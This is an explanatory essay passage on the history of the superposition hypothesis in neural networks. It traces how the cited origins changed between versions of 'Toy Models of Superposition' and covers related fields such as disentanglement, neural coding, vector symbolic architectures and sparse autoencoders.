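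Elhage and colleagues called this "model level" superposition, as opposed to the "feature level" superposition in their own paper, and wrote that it seemed quite related to their questions. In a later version, they explained that the two are connected because all the features of one stored model are needed together, so they can be treated as a group of highly correlated features. Their toy model with two such groups had kept the features within each group almost orthogonal and let the groups interfere with each other.

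The later version, on Anthropic's website, gives a different history. It begins with the word-sense research of Arora and colleagues, the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that its authors know of, and then turns to Goh's extension. It presents the study of polysemantic neurons as a parallel line of thought, and Cheung's work as separate from both.

| Subject | September 2022 version | Later web version |
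|---|---|---|
| Origins of superposition | Polysemantic neurons; Cheung and colleagues | Arora and colleagues, then Goh; polysemantic neurons in parallel; Cheung and colleagues separately |
| Finding features after training | A standard sparse coding problem | The same, with the name "dictionary learning" and a mention of prior work |
| Sparse coding as related work | No section | Its own section |
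| Disentanglement | A section | A longer section, with an argument about privileged bases |
| Neural coding | A section | Much the same section |
| Vector symbolic architectures and frames | Not discussed | Among the connections added after publication |
| Acknowledgments | Thanks to Goh and others for feedback | Also thanks to Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for work the authors "originally missed" |

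The new section on sparse coding mentions experiments by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge that came out in December 2022, so the current version can't be older than that.

Both versions acknowledge in their introductions that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". The earlier interpretability papers that the first version cited for it were *Zoom In* and *Softmax Linear Units*, both co-written by Olah, so most of the history it gave readers came from the same group.

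*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used the term "sparse coding" for the problem of finding features after training, and cited a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Olshausen also coauthored Cheung's paper, which *Toy Models* discussed, and the 2021 paper on BERT. But the first version of *Toy Models* lacked an account of earlier work applying sparse coding to the representations of neural networks.

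### An unresolved date

The SoLU paper is dated June 27, 2022, almost three months before the toy-models paper. Its related work section already credits Arora and colleagues with introducing "closely related ideas" and Goh with elaborating on them. It also lists sparse coding, dictionary learning and vector symbolic architectures among the fields with ideas related to superposition.

If this passage dates from June, Elhage and colleagues credited the word-sense research before leaving it out of their September paper, and the omission would be an oversight in that one paper. If they added the passage afterward, they may have learned of the research, or recognized its relevance, only after both papers were out.

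The page gives some support to the earlier date. Anthropic has added several notes to it since publication, under headings such as "Update" and "Caveat", but the credit to Arora and Goh is in the ordinary text. A "Follow-Up" note below the credit refers readers to the toy-models paper for a much more detailed discussion of related work, as a note added to an existing short passage naturally would.

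Other evidence suggests that the SoLU page was changed after its publication in June. Anthropic didn't label every change to its papers, since the new history in the toy-models paper also appears as ordinary text. Olah helped to draft both papers, and it would be odd for him to credit Arora in June and then name two other origins in September. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that readers had pointed out the additional connections after the toy-models paper appeared, but the SoLU page already names one of them, vector symbolic architectures.

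Neither argument settles the date, because authors can forget a reference between two papers, or know the name of a field without seeing how it relates to their own work. A copy of the SoLU page from the summer of 2022 would settle it.

### What the omission does and doesn't imply

Although the citation was missing in September 2022, at least one person involved knew the earlier research. Gabriel Goh, who had extended Arora's idea in 2016, was a coauthor of *Zoom In*, which proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues also thanked him for detailed feedback on the toy-models paper. His knowledge doesn't show that the people who wrote the passage on origins had the earlier work in mind.

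The thanks to Bricken and Narayan confirm that the authors had missed some related work, but not whether it was on word senses, sparse coding or something else.

It is also uncertain whether the neuron researchers arrived at superposition independently. The later history describes the two lines of research as parallel, and *Zoom In* used a different kind of evidence. Someone could propose superposition after seeing car and dog features mixed in a vision network, without having seen a word embedding. But Goh took part in both lines, so ideas or vocabulary could have passed between them. The acknowledgments and reference lists don't record who suggested what.

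### Disentanglement

From the start, the toy-models paper had sections on two neighboring fields. The first is disentanglement research, which, like the study of superposition, aims to separate a representation into independently meaningful parts. Elhage and colleagues trace it to an influential 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who wanted learned representations to separate the factors that explain variation in the data.

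Most of the later disentanglement research used generative models, which produce images or other data from a short vector. The research tries to make the model put one factor on each axis. In a model that generates faces, for example, one coordinate might control the lighting and another the angle of the head. Ordinary training gives the model no reason to arrange factors this way. Many such models sample the vector from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, so a rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, and the next layer can undo the rotation. In the vocabulary of the 2022 paper, disentanglement research tries to impose a privileged basis where there was none.

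Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is difficult. Disentanglement research often assumes that a few important variables, such as orientation, explain the data. But there might also be many rare features that are unimportant individually and matter a great deal together. A model that needed to represent them all would have more features than axes, so no method could give each feature its own axis.

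They also pointed out that requiring a Gaussian distribution might encourage superposition. A sparse feature that is active on 1% of inputs, with a value chosen uniformly between −1 and 1, has a kurtosis of 180, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Adding independent features of this kind with equal weights divides the excess over 3 by the number of features, so a coordinate that sums 1,000 of them has a kurtosis of about 3.18. Mixing many sparse features on each axis is therefore one way for a model to produce the required distribution.

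### Codes in the brain

The other original section covers neural coding, the study of how groups of biological neurons represent information. Both neural coding and superposition concern how many things a limited number of neurons can represent. Neuroscientists distinguish local codes, with one neuron for each thing, from distributed codes, in which many neurons together represent each thing. Elhage and colleagues argued that "distributed" covers two different ideas, and illustrated them with an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 paper *Local vs. Distributed Coding*.

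Suppose an animal has to recognize four shapes in four colors, 16 objects in all, with neurons that are either on or off. A local code needs 16 neurons. A second code needs only eight, four for shapes and four for colors. Elhage and colleagues call this decomposability, because the code describes each object by independent features. A third code numbers the objects and writes each number in binary, which takes only four neurons. Elhage and colleagues compare this to superposition, because the code represents more items than it has neurons.

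The binary code works only if the animal sees one object at a time. If a red triangle is 0001 and a blue square is 0010, the two together turn on the neurons for 0011, which stands for a third object. Similarly, sharing dimensions in the toy models did little harm as long as features seldom occurred together. Elhage and colleagues thought this emphasis on how often features occur together set their work apart from the neuroscience they had read.

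A code can also be fully distributed without superposition. In the German-and-code example, both neurons respond to each of two perpendicular features. Counting the neurons that respond to an object therefore can't reveal superposition.

Brains may have a privileged basis because of how neurons use energy, a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary artificial networks. If a neuron's energy use grows in proportion to its firing rate, a feature that puts a signal of 1 on one neuron uses 1 unit of energy. Spreading the same signal over four neurons, at 0.5 each, gives a vector of the same length but uses 2 units, so aligning features with neurons saves energy. If energy use instead grew with the square of the firing rate, both arrangements would use 1 unit, and no choice of axes would use less energy than another. Elhage and colleagues cited experimental evidence that seems to support proportional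 growth.

Neuroscientists have also proposed that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them to send over a small number of nerve fibers. This resembles the description of the residual stream as a bottleneck between wide MLP layers. Based on the absolute-value experiment, Elhage and colleagues suggested that brain areas might not need to fully decompress the signals before computing with them.

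Olah returned to the two meanings of "distributed" in a May 2023 note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*. He now called decomposability "composition", and argued that composition and superposition differ in how well they generalize and in what a linear map can compute from them. A representation can use both, but there is a tradeoff between them.

With the 16 objects, separate neurons for shape and color let the animal apply anything it learns about red to red objects it has never seen. But a linear readout of this code can only add a number for the color to a number for the shape. Its outputs for a red triangle and a blue square must therefore have the same sum as its outputs for a red square and a blue triangle, so it can't give 1 for each object in the first pair and 0 for each in the second.

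A code with a separate direction for each of the 16 objects has no such restriction. Eight neurons have room for 16 directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.36 in absolute value, so a readout could select any set of objects, with some interference. But learning about one red object would then reveal little about the others. Composition also makes features occur more often, because red appears in four of the 16 objects and the red triangle is only one. Features that occur more often cause more interference if they share dimensions.

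### Connections that came later

After the toy-models paper appeared, readers suggested further connections, which Elhage and colleagues listed with the warning that they didn't know the work well enough to review it in detail. One was vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for storing and manipulating symbols as long vectors. Like superposition, these methods rely on high-dimensional spaces having room for a vast number of nearly orthogonal vectors. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), whose coauthors also include Olshausen, describe "computing in superposition" as the distinguishing feature of these methods, a year before the toy-models paper made a similar claim about trained networks.

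These methods have an answer to a problem that the toy-models paper mentions but leaves aside. If red, triangle, blue and square are four features, then a scene with a red triangle and a blue square activates the same features as one with a red square and a blue triangle. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. A vector symbolic architecture can solve it with multiplication. Let R, T, B and Q be long random vectors of plus and minus ones for red, triangle, blue and square, and represent the scene as

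s = R∘T + B∘Q.

To find out which shape is red, multiply s by R. Since R∘R consists only of ones, this gives

R∘s = T + R∘B∘Q.

If the vectors have 10,000 entries, the dot product of this vector with T is about 10,000, while that with Q is typically between −150 and 150. The triangle therefore stands out clearly, and the blue square has become noise. Cheung and colleagues used the same operation to retrieve one model from among several.

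The main difference is that people design these vectors and operations, whereas a network has to learn its directions from data. *Attention as Binding* (2025) proposes that transformers learn something similar. In this reading, queries and keys stand for roles such as "color", values stand for what fills those roles, attention retrieves a value by its role, and the residual stream adds everything together. The paper attributes some failures of logical reasoning to embeddings that are not independent enough, which would cause interference. This is an interpretation of the architecture, and experiments on trained models would be needed to show that they use such a scheme.

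Superposition was also linked to frames, which generalize bases and, like superposition, allow more directions than dimensions. Some of the shapes in the toy models are well-known frames. For example, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane form the Mercedes-Benz frame. For any vector v, the squares of its projections onto the three directions add up to 3/2 times the squared length of v, so no direction in the plane is favored. The inverse of this factor, 2/3, is the dimensionality of each feature in a triangle.

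A frame makes it easy to recover v from its projections. For the Mercedes-Benz frame, multiplying each direction by its projection, adding the results and scaling the sum by 2/3 gives v. In superposition the problem is reversed, because the network has to recover the strengths of the features that produced v from v itself. Many combinations of strengths give the same v, so frame theory alone can't identify the right one. The network has to rely on another constraint, such as the strengths being sparse or never negative.

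### Reinvention or a different question?

Some critics see the omissions as part of a wider pattern. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that researchers who study interpretability for AI safety form a rather isolated community that tends to reinvent or rename existing ideas. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history behind such complaints. Researchers in natural language processing had long been studying the internals of language models when a separate community formed around the term "mechanistic interpretability", and the two developed in parallel with different customs and networks of researchers.

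This history could explain how a group that had worked on image classifiers before language models overlooked Arora's research in natural language processing. It doesn't explain everything, because Goh belonged to the vision group himself.

In the later web version, Elhage and colleagues reply to the criticism as it concerns disentanglement. They write that disentanglement research starts with a representation that has no privileged basis and tries to create one. Their own work starts with neurons, which have a privileged basis by default and often respond to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons are then an anomaly, which they explain with the superposition hypothesis. They aim to find the features despite superposition rather than impose a basis.

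This describes the research on MLP neurons well but fits the rest of the 2022 paper less well. The paper says that superposition can also occur in representations without a privileged basis, such as word embeddings, and the hidden layer of its first toy model has no privileged basis. For those cases, a better reply is that disentanglement research usually looks for a few factors that could each have their own axis, while superposition involves too many features for that.

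Sparse coding allows more directions than dimensions and needs no privileged basis, so neither reply applies to it. Arora and colleagues had shown this structure in word embeddings, Yun and colleagues had looked for it in a transformer, and both had used the word "superposition". So the idea that a network's vectors are sparse sums of many directions was not new in 2022.

Sparse coding can find a set of directions that describes a collection of vectors well, but that alone doesn't show that a network uses those directions. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues chose the features, so they could check that training had stored more features than there were dimensions. They call this direct demonstration their main contribution for interpretability researchers, and write that they know of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. They also offer a theory of when and why superposition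 occurs.

### Sparse coding as a tool

In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues state the problem of finding features after training as a matrix factorization. Let H be a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. The task is to find two matrices with

H ≈ AB,

where each row of B is the direction of a feature and each row of A lists the strengths of the features for one input. Most entries of A have to be zero.

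Without that last condition, the answer would not be unique. For any invertible matrix M, replacing A with AM and B with M⁻¹B leaves the product unchanged, so the data alone are not enough to distinguish the true directions from mixtures of them. The same argument shows why a linear layer has no privileged basis. But multiplying a sparse A by M usually makes its zeros nonzero, so choosing the sparsest A rules out most mixtures. Under suitable conditions, only the true features remain, up to order and scale.

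Classic methods alternate between the two matrices. They start with a guess for the directions in B, write each activation vector as a combination of a few of them, adjust the directions to reduce the remaining error, and repeat. Elhage and colleagues note that neuroscientists who apply sparse coding usually treat the neurons as the sparse code for an image, whereas researchers studying superposition treat the neurons as the data and look for a sparse code underlying them.

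Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from December 2022. Their sparse autoencoder replaces the search for each row of A with a single neural network layer, which makes the method practical for very large datasets.

The autoencoder's L1 penalty also favors learning new directions. In the earlier example with three features, an autoencoder that has learned only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can already reproduce the vector (3, 4) exactly, but also learning (0.6, 0.8) lowers the penalty from 7 to 5.

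Sharkey and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They generated a set of features and combined a few at a time, so they could compare the features the autoencoder learned with the true ones. In their summary, which Elhage and colleagues published alongside the web version of the toy-models paper, they report that the two sets were almost identical.

They also tried to estimate the number of features without being told, since nobody knows it for a real network. They compared three signs:

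- the number of dead neurons, which are neurons in the autoencoder that never become active and may indicate that it has more of them than there are features to find
- the autoencoder's loss at different sizes
- the agreement between autoencoders of different sizes, because true features should turn up in each of them while arbitrary directions should not

On the artificial data, all three looked as though they might be suitable for counting the features of a real network.

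The method succeeded partly because every vector in the data was a sparse sum of fixed directions, as the method assumes. When the researchers applied the autoencoder to activations from a small language model, the results were inconclusive. They thought their autoencoders might have been too small or trained too briefly. It was also possible that the activations didn't have this structure, and the experiment couldn't show which explanation was correct.

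Sharkey and colleagues said they were inspired by the toy-models paper, particularly its discussion of how to find features after training. Arora had used sparse coding to explain the meanings of words, and Yun had used it to describe the representations in BERT. The toy-models paper gave researchers another reason to use sparse coding, which might undo superposition and produce the complete list of features that they had been unable to get from neurons. In 2023, larger autoencoders found interpretable features in language models, including the one-layer transformer studied in "Towards Monosemanticity". That paper's lead author, Trenton Bricken, had earlier pointed Elhage and colleagues to work they had missed.
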